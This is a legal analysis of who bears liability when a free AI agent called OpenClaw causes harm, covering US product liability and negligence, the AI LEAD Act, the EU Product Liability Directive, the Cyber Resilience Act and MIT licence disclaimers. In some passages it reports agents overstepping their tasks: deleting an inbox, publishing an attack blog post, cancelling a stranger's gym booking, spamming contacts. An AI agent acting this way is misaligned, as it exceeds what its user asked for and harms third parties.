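The ruling is useful to claimants, but it isn't a strong precedent. It came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no appeal court reviewed it. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' lawsuits, so no jury has decided whether the app was defective.

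Other courts have been more reluctant. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube were negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But the court would not extend product liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In July 2025 a New York appeal court voted 3–2 to dismiss Meta, Google and Reddit from a lawsuit over a mass shooting in Buffalo, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court Avoids ‘Can of Worms’ With Algorithm Liability Decision* (2025). With a vote that close, the question is hardly settled there either.

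In *Are Apps Products?*, Sanchez (2026) finds that trial courts have answered this question inconsistently because no higher authority guides them. She discusses a federal case on social media addiction in which the court examined each function of an app separately instead of classifying the whole app. The coordinated California lawsuits against OpenAI may produce the next important ruling.

This approach suits agents better than chatbots. When OpenClaw deletes an inbox, the harm comes from a command the program ran, not from something a person read. The attack on Scott Shambaugh is a harder case because the harm came from the words of a blog post. A court might still treat the lack of an approval step before publication as a design choice, much as Judge Conway treated the lack of an age check.

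Anyone can add a skill to ClawHub, including a malicious one. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may protect the directory, because it protects websites from liability as publishers of material that other people supply. The law firm Quinn Emanuel contrasts the New York decision with *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court allowed some claims because TikTok's algorithm had allegedly recommended harmful videos to a child. If other courts adopt that reasoning, a directory that recommends particular skills would have a weaker defense than one that only lists them.

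### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would make every AI system a "covered product", which would end the argument over whether software qualifies. It would also go further than existing law in several ways that matter for free agents:

- A "developer" would be anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for personal use, commercial use or use by somebody else. Nothing in the definition depends on charging for it.
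- Developers would be strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous at the time of "sale or distribution". The danger could arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- Harm would include financial and reputational injury, which American product liability claims usually don't cover.
- A foreign developer would have to appoint someone living in the United States to receive legal papers before making a system available there.

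The bill's definitions and liability rules do not exempt free software. Read literally, they would cover an Austrian hobbyist who uploads an agent to GitHub. It is unclear whether the bill's sponsors had such a person in mind, since their findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots and the need for certainty in the industry.

The bill would also make declared limits more important. It calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a "deployer", even if the use is personal. A deployer who intentionally misuses a system contrary to its intended use would be liable as a developer for the resulting harm. If the developer had specified no intended use, a court would infer one from the target market and how the system was distributed. An author could therefore gain a good deal from stating clearly what an agent is for, and a user who knowingly ignored the statement could be responsible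 for a client's loss.

As of August 2026, the bill had not received a vote. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, shows that two more senators became cosponsors in March 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Members of Congress have since proposed other bills. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced one that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

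### Whether giving code away counts as a business

Strict product liability applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. The *Restatement (Second)* gives the example of a housewife who once sells her neighbour a jar of jam and is not strictly liable for it because she is not in the food business. In late 2025, Steinberger was similarly a private person with a hobby, but he offered his software to the whole world and kept developing it.

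A business can be held liable for a product it gives away. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* includes commercial suppliers who provide products to promote some other commercial activity, such as a supermarket that hands out free samples. A company that sells access to language models and offers a free AI agent could be another example.

OpenAI sells access to its models and is a major donor to the OpenClaw Foundation. A claimant could argue that the foundation gives the agent away to help OpenAI sell that access. The foundation would reply that it is a separate non-profit and that users can choose another company's model. No American court seems to have decided a case like this. In *What you ship might sue you*, the lawyer Pusey (2025) warned open-source developers that courts could treat a project as commercially distributed when a company funds or employs its maintainers. She presented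 this as a possibility, not existing law.

The ruling in *Garcia* helps authors a little. Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component in Character.AI. Judge Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing infrastructure to the app. Character.AI's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. The author of a free agent might compare publishing code to Google making its technology public, but the comparison is imperfect because a packager copies the author's actual code.

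### What a negligence claim must show

Negligence law doesn't require the defendant to be in business. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares free code with donated food and blood, and finds that under traditional American case law a donor's charitable motive makes no difference to liability. Legislatures have since given food and blood donors partial protection, but generally not for gross negligence. (Choi wants a similarly forgiving standard for code.)

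The claimant first has to establish a duty of care. In *Garcia*, the judge held that the defendants had a duty because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that they could control. That reasoning could also apply to an agent released as free software. But an author controls only the official releases, and can't withdraw a copy that somebody else has modified and rented out.

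The next question is whether the author was careless, and this partly depends on how many people use the software. Suppose a safeguard would take the author D dollars' worth of work, cost users nothing, and save each of N users an expected loss of S dollars a year. Over one year, leaving it out fails Learned Hand's test when

D < N × S

If writing the safeguard takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, its cost, D, is $4,000. Suppose S, the yearly saving per user, is five cents (both figures are invented). With 100 users, the safeguard saves $5 a year and the author can reasonably skip it. With 100,000 users, it saves $5,000 a year and the author should write it. The formula does not account for whether anyone pays the author for those 40 hours, and it is unclear how much allowance a court would make for that.

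Choi's account of XZ Utils shows how hard it can be to say what a careful volunteer would have done. This free compression program is part of almost every Linux system, but for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it alone. From 2021, a contributor called JiaT75 earned trust through useful work, while other accounts pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin gave JiaT75 access in January 2023. About a year later, JiaT75 added a backdoor, a secret way into computers running the program. Another volunteer noticed it before it spread widely.

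If the backdoor had shut down a hospital, an injured patient would have had to prove that a reasonable maintainer would have refused help from someone with such a good record, which would probably be difficult. Carelessness would be easier to prove against an author who knew of a serious flaw and kept recommending the software for sensitive work, which Pusey also identifies as a risk.

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields people who volunteer for a non-profit from liability for ordinary negligence in that work, but not for gross negligence or recklessness. It doesn't protect the organisation or its paid staff. Unpaid contributors to the OpenClaw Foundation might qualify if the foundation meets the Act's definition of a non-profit. Steinberger would not have qualified in November 2025, because he was working for himself.

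Lawsuits against open-source authors are rare. In one of the few examples, an English case, a company called Tulip Trading claimed to have lost access to about $4 billion in bitcoin and sued the developers of the bitcoin software for refusing to change the code so that it could get the money back. According to Hansen Partnership, a software developer's blog, the company lost at first because of the licence's disclaimer, but an appeal court revived the claim. The appeal court decided only that the claim should go to trial, not that the developers owed the company anything.

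#### When the only loss is money

A claimant who proves carelessness may still recover nothing if the only harm was financial. Choi notes that since the mid-1990s, courts have mostly left software losses to contract law when nobody was physically injured. One reason is that a single mistake can cause financial loss to a huge number of people, with no obvious limit. Another is that businesses can agree in advance who will bear such losses.

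In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of their homes. California's highest court held that the businesses could not recover the lost income in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A shop that loses a contract because a stranger's AI agent sent it a false message may be unable to recover its loss for the same reason.

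The economic loss rule has exceptions that vary by state. Some courts allow a claim when the parties had a special relationship, and some have allowed negligence claims over data breaches. Florida has limited the rule to product liability since *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), but a claimant there must still establish a duty of care. Claims over deleted files are particularly uncertain because courts disagree about whether data is property.

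### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's new Directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), covers software whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. It treats a developer of software, including an AI system, as a manufacturer, and liability doesn't depend on fault. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. One example in the recitals is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

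The Directive covers only products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, so it is unclear how courts will treat an agent installed before then and updated afterward. A substantial modification can turn an old product into a new one, but a routine security fix will not. A release like version 2.0 of OpenClaw would come closer to counting as a substantial modification.

#### When the supply of free software is commercial

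Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, contributing to such software or uploading it to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market, unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. Supply by a non-profit is also non-commercial in principle, with the same exception.

The Directive doesn't define commercial activity, but the recitals give some guidance:

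- Charging a price makes the supply commercial.
- So does requiring personal data in exchange, if the supplier uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.
- Supplying something free can also be commercial, for example as part of a sponsoring campaign.

An agent that asked for an email address to send advertisements would lose the exemption, but one that collected crash reports only to fix security flaws would not lose it for that reason. Corporate donations are harder to classify because the recitals do not mention them.

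The recitals also state that information is not a product, and give "the mere source code of software" as an example. A programmer who publishes only source code could use this as a defence. It would probably not help OpenClaw's developers much, because they distribute installers and packages that run as soon as the user has set them up.

#### Why companies answer for the free code they use

Suppose a company builds OpenClaw into a paid assistant and a defect in OpenClaw's code destroys a customer's files. Under the recitals, the customer can claim against the company, which chose the component and sold the assistant. The customer can't claim against the author as long as the author supplied the code outside a commercial activity, because the author then never placed it on the market. If the author had supplied the code commercially, the customer could claim against both.

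The company may also be liable for skills and the language model. A manufacturer is responsible for add-ons that it supplies, authorises or presents as part of its product, even if a third party wrote them. The recitals give the example of a television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the manufacturers of the television and the app are both liable.

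A manufacturer is not responsible merely because it makes a connection technically possible, recommends certain brands or fails to prohibit an add-on. A packager who advertises a set of built-in skills would therefore be responsible for them, but probably not for a skill the customer found independently. A language model is probably a component of the agent if the packager supplies access to it, but this is less clear if the customer connects their own model.

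#### Which losses the Directive covers

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property that the victim uses only for work doesn't count, nor does data that they use for work, even if they also use it privately. A freelancer could claim for a laptop used for both work and private purposes, but not for a contact list used for both.

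The table compares the kinds of loss each law covers, assuming that the claimant can prove everything else.

| Harm | US tort law | EU Directive | AI LEAD Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends a dangerous insulin dose and the user falls ill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It deletes family photos that have no backup | Uncertain | Yes | Probably |
| It deletes a company's customer records | Uncertain | No | Probably |
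| It commits the user to a payment of $31,000 | Usually not | No | Yes |
| It sends someone's medical letter to the wrong person | Perhaps, under privacy law | No, but data protection law may apply | Possibly |

This leaves out many of the losses that agents are most likely to cause. Even for the family photos, the user can't claim for lost data if they can restore them from a backup for free. But national negligence and contract law still apply, so a loss that the Directive doesn't cover may be recoverable in some member states.

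#### National laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt them. It is uncertain how many will meet it. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has notified.

If a state is late putting the Directive into national law, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive alone against a private author or company. The court has to apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as possible. Two people with identical claims could get different results for a while, depending on where they live.

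### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Regulators enforce it, and it doesn't itself entitle an injured person to damages. But a court deciding whether a product is defective under the Product Liability Directive must consider safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

During negotiations on the Act, Hansen Partnership argued that its exemption for non-commercial software would help few projects, because foundations and corporate money had made most open source commercial. The final text puts many foundations in a separate category, the open-source software steward. A steward must be an organisation, not an individual, and can't be a manufacturer. It must provide sustained support for developing specific free software intended for commercial use and ensure that the software remains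 viable.

A steward's duties, in Article 24, are much lighter than a manufacturer's:

- It must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities.
- It must cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market, and give them that documentation if they ask for it with reasons.
- It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in the development. It must also report severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for that work.

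Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules. The Act's reporting rules for manufacturers have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other provisions apply from 11 December 2027. The article that extends reporting to stewards also applies from the later date, so stewards can argue that they don't have to report until then.

### Applying the rules to OpenClaw

| | One person's project | Foundation with corporate support | Paid hosted service |
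|---|---|---|---|
| US strict product liability | Unlikely | Uncertain | Possible, if the service is a product |
| US negligence | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Exempt | Probably exempt for the free version | Applies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Probably no duties | Probably a steward | Depends on what the company supplies |

#### One person's project

In late 2025 Steinberger was publishing a free hobby project on his own. An American claimant would struggle to show that he was in the business of distributing products, and so would probably have to prove negligence. The new EU Directive doesn't apply to versions from that period. Its 1985 predecessor exempts a producer who neither made the product for an economic purpose nor supplied it in the course of a business, and lawyers never agreed whether it covered downloaded software.

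Claims under national law are less predictable. German lawyers often treat a free download as a gift, and under section 521 of the German Civil Code a donor is liable only for intent or gross negligence. It is debatable whether this limit also applies to claims by a third party who received no gift.

Steinberger's later job at OpenAI doesn't make his earlier releases commercial. A claimant might argue that he was advertising his skills, but that reasoning would make almost every programmer's hobby projects commercial.

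#### A foundation with corporate support

The foundation's status is the least certain of the three. It has full-time staff and corporate donors, publishes releases constantly and promotes the software for business use. An American court could find that the foundation is in the business of distributing a product, even if no one pays for it.

The foundation starts from a better position under the EU Directive because it is a non-profit. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act also state that financial support from manufacturers doesn't by itself make free software commercial. A court might use this to interpret the Directive, but doesn't have to. If the foundation charges for OpenClaw Enterprise, the Directive would apply to that product, and a claimant could argue that the free version exists to attract paying customers.

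The foundation fits the definition of a steward quite well, since companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft build products on its code. Enforcement is harder because the foundation is American, but the Act is not limited to European organisations. The foundation's published security policy and review programme would already cover part of what a steward must document.

#### A paid hosted service

A company that charges for a hosted OpenClaw is plainly in business. In the United States it could still argue, as Character.AI did, that it provides a service rather than a product. A court might accept this for the hosting but treat the agent's permission settings as a product. The company's customers also have a contract with it, and a claim under that contract is likely to be their best way to recover purely financial losses.

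In the EU, the Directive applies even if the company hosts the software and customers use it over the internet. The company is liable for defects in OpenClaw's code as well as in its own changes, and it can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software products together with the remote processing they depend on, but it may not cover a service that runs entirely on the company's servers. A customer who talks to a hosted agent through Telegram may not have received a product from the company as the Act defines one. If the company also supplies its own app or sells a small computer with OpenClaw preinstalled, it will probably have a manufacturer's full duties from December 2027.

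## Deciding what a disclaimer takes away

A supplier who could otherwise be liable will usually point to a disclaimer. For example, when a commenter defended a user's request for a refund over faulty board papers, Steinberger cited OpenClaw's licence, which supplies the software "as is". Whether such a disclaimer is a good defence depends on who is suing, what they lost and whether anybody sold them anything.

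### The MIT licence, phrase by phrase

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence. The standard text, in the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, is short, and the lawyer Mitchell (2016), in *The MIT License, Line by Line*, explains nearly every word of it. These are the phrases that matter for liability:

- "to any person obtaining a copy": the licence gives permission to everyone who gets a copy of the software, and to nobody else.
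- "without restriction": people may use the software for anything. A company that connects OpenClaw to its payroll may be ignoring the documentation, but it isn't breaking the licence.
- "as is": the user takes the software with whatever faults it has.
- "without warranty of any kind, express or implied": a warranty is a promise about a product. An express warranty is one that the supplier actually makes, and an implied warranty is one that the law adds.
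- "merchantability": an implied promise by a professional seller that goods are of at least average quality and fit for their ordinary purposes.
- "fitness for a particular purpose": an implied promise that arises when a seller knows what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller to choose them.
- "noninfringement": a promise that the software doesn't violate somebody else's intellectual property.
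- "any claim, damages or other liability": the user can recover nothing. Paid licences more often set a cap, such as a multiple of the past year's fees.
- "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise": this covers careless conduct as well as broken promises. Without the word "tort", some courts would apply the clause only to contract claims.

The clause protects only "the authors or copyright holders". Contributors normally keep the copyright in what they write, so the hundreds of people who worked on version 2.0 are probably protected for their own parts. The foundation is probably protected too if its employees write code, because American employers generally own the copyright in their employees' work. But model providers and packagers that host an unmodified copy are neither authors nor copyright holders, so they need their own terms.

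A customer who rents a hosted agent may never obtain a copy of the software, so it's doubtful that the author's disclaimer applies to that customer. When a packager hands over a copy, it has to include the licence text, which is how the disclaimer is supposed to reach later users. Mitchell complains that many web developers ignore this condition.

### Four texts that people confuse

Developers often put several kinds of notice on the same page, and they have different effects. Here is how each might deal with an agent that can delete email:

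- A warranty disclaimer withdraws a promise: "We don't promise that the agent will handle your email correctly." It answers a complaint that the software was worse than promised, but not a complaint that its author was careless.
- A limit on liability restricts what the user can recover: "We won't pay for lost email, even if the loss was our fault."
- A safety warning gives information: "The agent can delete email permanently, so keep a backup." It doesn't take away anyone's claim, though it may help to show that the supplier was careful enough.
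- A list of forbidden uses restricts the user: "Don't connect the agent to a mailbox that contains medical records." Someone who ignores it may lose permission to use the software or break a contract, but it doesn't settle who pays for the damage.

The MIT licence contains a warranty disclaimer and a limit on liability, but no warnings or forbidden uses. A variant called the JSON licence adds that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", which Mitchell considers a nuisance. OpenClaw's statement that no setup is "perfectly secure" is a warning, so the project can't use it as a limit on liability. Its security policy puts certain uses out of scope, but that doesn't limit liability either.

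Hansen Partnership gives the usual reason for disclaimers in free software, that an unpaid author can't take on an open-ended duty to fix everybody's problems. Companies such as Cygnus, founded in 1989, made a business of selling the support that authors didn't promise. A packager that charges for OpenClaw is in a similar business, so it has less justification for disclaiming everything too.

### American rules that depend on a sale

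Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions. Its warranty rules are in Article 2, which covers sales of goods. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but a sale also requires a price. Someone who downloads OpenClaw for free therefore probably gets no implied warranty under the Code, with or without the disclaimer. The rules matter much more to a packager that sells, say, a small computer with the agent preinstalled.

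Section 2-316 governs the exclusion of warranties. In New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, a written exclusion of the warranty of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous. The phrase "as is" can also exclude all implied warranties, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. The section doesn't expressly require "as is" to be conspicuous, but many courts do, according to *Sales and Leases*, a text on American commercial law. Some states are stricter, such as Massachusetts, which doesn't let businesses exclude the implied warranties on consumer goods.

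The MIT disclaimer is in capital letters, which are meant to make it conspicuous. Mitchell points out that courts have criticised this practice and that capitals mostly discourage reading. A packager would do better to put a plain sentence next to the payment button.

An express promise is much harder to disclaim. If a packager advertises that its agent "always asks before deleting anything", a general disclaimer in the terms does not override that promise when the two can't reasonably be reconciled. The packager might still keep the advertisement out of evidence if the written contract states that it is the whole agreement.

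Section 2-719(3) concerns consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a defect, such as a contract lost because the agent deleted a bid. Under the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, a seller may exclude these damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court won't enforce it. An exclusion is presumed unconscionable for personal injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial losses. A court would therefore probably enforce a packager's exclusion against an accounting firm that lost a client, but probably not against a customer who took a dangerous dose of insulin.

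A hosted agent may count as a service rather than a sale of goods. When a deal includes both, courts often ask which part predominates. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) describes a case in which a company billed a Minnesota creamery $34,573.27 for restoring its well. Only $8,329.45 of that was for a new pump, so the court treated the contract as one for services. This helped the creamery, because Minnesota's limits on negligence claims for financial loss applied to sales of goods.

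#### *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*

In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth in New Jersey for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she heard a crack, the steering wheel spun and the car hit a brick wall. Chrysler had promised on the back of the order form to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, and had excluded every other warranty.

In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the exclusion was void. The clause on the front that referred buyers to the back was in tiny type, and an ordinary reader wouldn't have realised that accepting the warranty meant giving up claims for injury. The major carmakers also all used the same warranty, so a buyer couldn't get better terms by going to Ford. Helen hadn't signed anything, but the ruling extended the implied warranty to the buyer's family and to others using the car with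 his consent, according to *Sales*, a Michigan Law Review note.

Nearly all open-source licences disclaim everything, so they are about as uniform as those car warranties. The MIT clause is more explicit than Chrysler's, though, because it mentions tort. The Henningsens had also paid for their car, and they won on a warranty that came with the sale, after the trial judge had dismissed their negligence claims. *Henningsen* would therefore be more useful to a packager's customer than to someone who downloaded the agent for free.

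### American rules that apply without a sale

#### Releases that affect the public interest

Hugo Tunkl entered a charitable research hospital at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1956. To be admitted, he had to sign a release from liability for negligence by the hospital's employees. He was sedated and in great pain when he signed, but a jury found that he knew or should have known what the release meant. He later sued over the alleged negligence of two doctors.

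In the California Supreme Court's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the judges refused to enforce the release because it affected the public interest. They listed the signs of such a contract, and a contract can qualify without having all of them:

- The business is of a type that is suitable for public regulation.
- Its service is important to the public and a practical necessity for some people.
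- It offers the service to anyone, or to anyone who meets its standards.
- It has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
- It uses standard terms and doesn't let customers pay extra for protection against negligence.
- The customer's person or property comes under its control.

OpenClaw is open to anyone, its standard terms come with no paid alternative, and its users give it access to their files and accounts. But hardly anyone needs it the way a patient needs a hospital, so a California court might well enforce the release against a hobbyist. A case against a packager whose agent manages a diabetic's insulin would be much closer to *Tunkl*.

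The hospital also argued that the release should at least bind patients who didn't pay. The judges disagreed, because the duty of care came from tort as well as contract and was the same for everybody. So an author can't assume that a disclaimer is valid just because the software is free. California also generally refuses to enforce releases from gross negligence, under *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). Louisiana voids clauses that exclude liability for physical injury in advance.

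#### Personal injury from new products

Under Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, which Steenson quotes from its final draft, a disclaimer does not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to persons caused by a new product. The rule doesn't require a sale, but it wouldn't help someone suing a hobbyist who isn't in the business of distributing products.

The section leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power can accept reduced liability in return for something such as guaranteed compensation without a lawsuit. Few people who install an agent are both well informed and able to bargain.

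It also leaves out harm to property. Under the broader rule in the older *Restatement (Second)*, a disclaimer does not affect a strict liability claim. Sophia, an online education company, notes that courts disagree about applying that rule between businesses. In *Keystone Aeronautics v. Enstrom* (1974), a federal appeals court held that Pennsylvania law lets businesses of roughly equal strength waive strict liability if they do so clearly.

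#### Whether the user agreed

Lawyers disagree about whether an open-source licence is a contract or only a permission with conditions. Either way, a user can deny having agreed to its terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that licence terms did not bind people who had downloaded a free program from a page where they had to scroll past the download button to see the terms. Someone who installs OpenClaw by pasting a command from a video could make the same argument. OpenClaw's author could reply that the user had no right to copy the software except under the licence.

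Courts also read these clauses narrowly. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), a student parachutist had waived "any and all claims" against his instructor, but New York's highest court let him sue because the waiver didn't plainly cover the instructor's own negligence. The MIT clause is clearer because it mentions tort, but it doesn't use the word "negligence" either.

### The EU and the United Kingdom

The most important EU rule is Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), under which neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a supplier's liability to the injured person. This holds even without a sale, as long as the supplier is acting commercially. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a cut-off that was moved by a day in a correction published in May 2026.

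Article 15 protects only claims that the Directive covers. The disclaimer in a packager's terms has no effect on a claim that its agent destroyed a customer's family photos, but it may be valid if the agent destroyed a company's customer records, because that claim falls under national law. Suppliers can still agree among themselves who ultimately bears the cost.

In the United Kingdom, a business can't exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 sets this rule for consumers and the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 sets it for everyone else. Both laws cover notices as well as contract terms, so it matters little whether a licence counts as a contract. For other losses caused by negligence, an exclusion has to be fair to a consumer, or reasonable where the 1977 Act applies. Both laws can apply without a sale, but only to people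 acting in the course of a business, so Steinberger's hobby project in late 2025 may have fallen outside them.

### Why the licence does not bind a third party

A disclaimer of liability works like a promise by the user not to sue. The client whose invoice went to a stranger made no such promise, and neither did the contacts whom Chris Boyd's agent reportedly spammed. A user can't give up somebody else's claim by downloading a program, even if the disclaimer uses words as broad as "in no event".

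The licence doesn't protect the user from the client, because the user isn't an author or copyright holder. If a user dies, the family may not count as a third party, because in some states their claim depends on the claim the user would have had. A valid release can then defeat the family's claim.

An author worried about third parties can ask users for an indemnity, a promise to cover the author's costs if someone else sues. Auto-GPT's notice contained one, but the MIT licence doesn't. Hansen Partnership proposes adding one to open-source licences. It would apply to anyone who offers the software where the law imposes a duty to keep products secure.

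Mitchell, in *Unlimited Indemnity for Unpaid Developers?*, objects that making users indemnify developers puts the cost on the wrong people, since developers are usually best placed to find and fix the flaws. He compares it to a friend offering you a free old car if you agree to pay for any injury it causes. An indemnity also doesn't stop the client from suing the developer, and it is worth only as much as the user can pay.

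### What a model provider's usage terms can do

Model providers commonly forbid customers from using their models for certain purposes, such as breaking into other people's systems. An agent can't agree to these terms or be sued for breaking them, so the account holder is responsible. This is often the user, but it is the packager if the packager supplies access to the model. OpenClaw's author is not a party to the user's agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI.

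The account holder can be in breach of contract without intending anything wrong, because contract liability doesn't usually depend on fault. Andrew had only asked whether he could move up the gym waiting list, but his agent cancelled a stranger's place, which may have broken a ban on unauthorised access. Whether Andrew was in breach would depend on the contract's wording, for example whether he had promised only not to do certain things himself or had accepted responsibility for everything done through his account.

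The provider's most effective remedy is to cut off access. According to the Argus Report's *Anthropic Banned OpenClaw's Founder While He Was Following the Rules*, Anthropic stopped customers from using its flat-rate subscriptions with OpenClaw in April 2026, so they had to pay by the token, at up to 50 times the cost. On 10 April, Anthropic also suspended the account of OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, although he had reportedly switched to the permitted kind of access. Tinycore Studios' *Anthropic Banned OpenClaw's Creator From Claude. Then Reinstate Him* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored the account within hours and that one of its engineers wrote that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

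Suspension is a crude way to prevent harm, because it normally comes after the provider has noticed a problem, and the user can then switch to another model. OpenClaw Launchpad's *Peter Steinberger* lists alternatives from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies, as well as models that run on the user's own computer, which no provider can switch off remotely.

The terms may limit what the account holder can recover from the provider, subject to the same rules as any other disclaimer, but they don't limit a third party's claim against the provider. The gym customer couldn't normally sue Andrew for breaking his agreement with Anthropic, because that agreement wasn't made for the customer's benefit. The customer would need a separate claim in tort. A lawyer might use the ban as evidence that the provider had foreseen the danger.

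### Which disclaimers are likely to hold

In the table below, the user is a private person who downloaded OpenClaw for free and is suing its author. The business customer is a company suing the packager it pays. The third party has not agreed to any terms. Each is assumed to have a claim that would be valid without the disclaimer, except where the table notes a problem.

The money column is for purely financial loss. Under the Restatement, a financial loss that results from someone's injury is classed with the injury. In an example Steenson quotes, a mislabelled anaesthetic machine kills a dental patient, and the dentist can claim for the business she loses because of the bad publicity.

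The user with the faulty board papers had a purely financial loss and had paid Steinberger nothing, so the "as is" reply was probably right in that case.

| Claimant | Injury | Property or data | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Probably fails if the author is acting commercially, under section 18, Article 15 or UK law. Uncertain for a hobbyist, as US states differ on releases. | Probably holds in the US if the user agreed to the licence. Fails in the EU for private property and data if the Directive applies. | Probably holds in the US, where negligence claims for such losses are weak anyway. In the EU and UK it depends on national law. |
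| Business customer | A company can't suffer an injury. An injured employee who did not accept the terms is a third party. | Probably holds if the terms are clear, because courts give businesses more freedom to allocate risk. May fail for gross negligence. | Probably holds, since section 2-719(3) does not presume that excluding commercial losses is unfair. An express promise may survive. |
| Third party | Fails, because the third party never agreed to it. | Fails for the same reason, though courts disagree about whether data is property. | Fails for the same reason, but US tort law often denies the claim anyway. |

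## Dividing the loss among the people and companies involved

Even if every disclaimer fails, the claimant still has to decide whom to sue. If several people or companies contributed to the harm, the court has to decide how much each owes and who covers the share of anyone who can't pay or can't be found.

### What each party controls and knows

American juries usually divide fault by comparing how careless each party was and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. Both depend largely on what the party controlled and what it knew.

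| Party | What it controls | What it is likely to know | Duty it may owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The code, the defaults and the official documentation | Flaws that people report, but not what a particular user is doing | Reasonable care in design and warnings, if it owes a duty at all |
| Skill writer | The skill's text and any code that comes with it | What the skill really does | Not to publish something harmful, deliberately or carelessly |
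| Packager | The version, settings and often the models and skills that customers get | Who its customers are, and sometimes what their agents do | A commercial supplier's duties, plus whatever its contract promises |
| Model provider | The model's training and access to it | The text that reaches the model, but not always the result | Unsettled |
| Employer | Whether and how staff may use agents at work | Which systems staff can reach | Care in supervision, plus liability for mistakes staff make at work |
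| User | The task, the permissions and usually the approval settings | Who could get hurt if the agent goes wrong | Reasonable care towards other people |

*Building Responsible AI Agents*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes the division of liability among developers, platforms and users as unresolved. The model provider's position is probably the least clear. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)*, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A company that only sells access to a general-purpose model can argue that neither condition applies.

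That argument is weaker for a company that also supplies the agent. TechNode's *OpenClaw sparks boom as Chinese firms race into the AI agent era* (2026) describes two examples, Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw and MiniMax's MaxClaw. Both companies make language models, so each could be both packager and model provider.

Other arrangements involve more people and companies. Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud's AgentBay jointly launched a hosted version of OpenClaw. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that engineers in China were charging 500 yuan, about $72, to install the software at a customer's home or office. An installer chooses settings, as a packager does, but has probably left long before anything goes wrong. When Tencent's own engineers set up OpenClaw for students and retirees in Shenzhen, the company could see that not all its users were programmers.

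### What packagers' terms leave to the user

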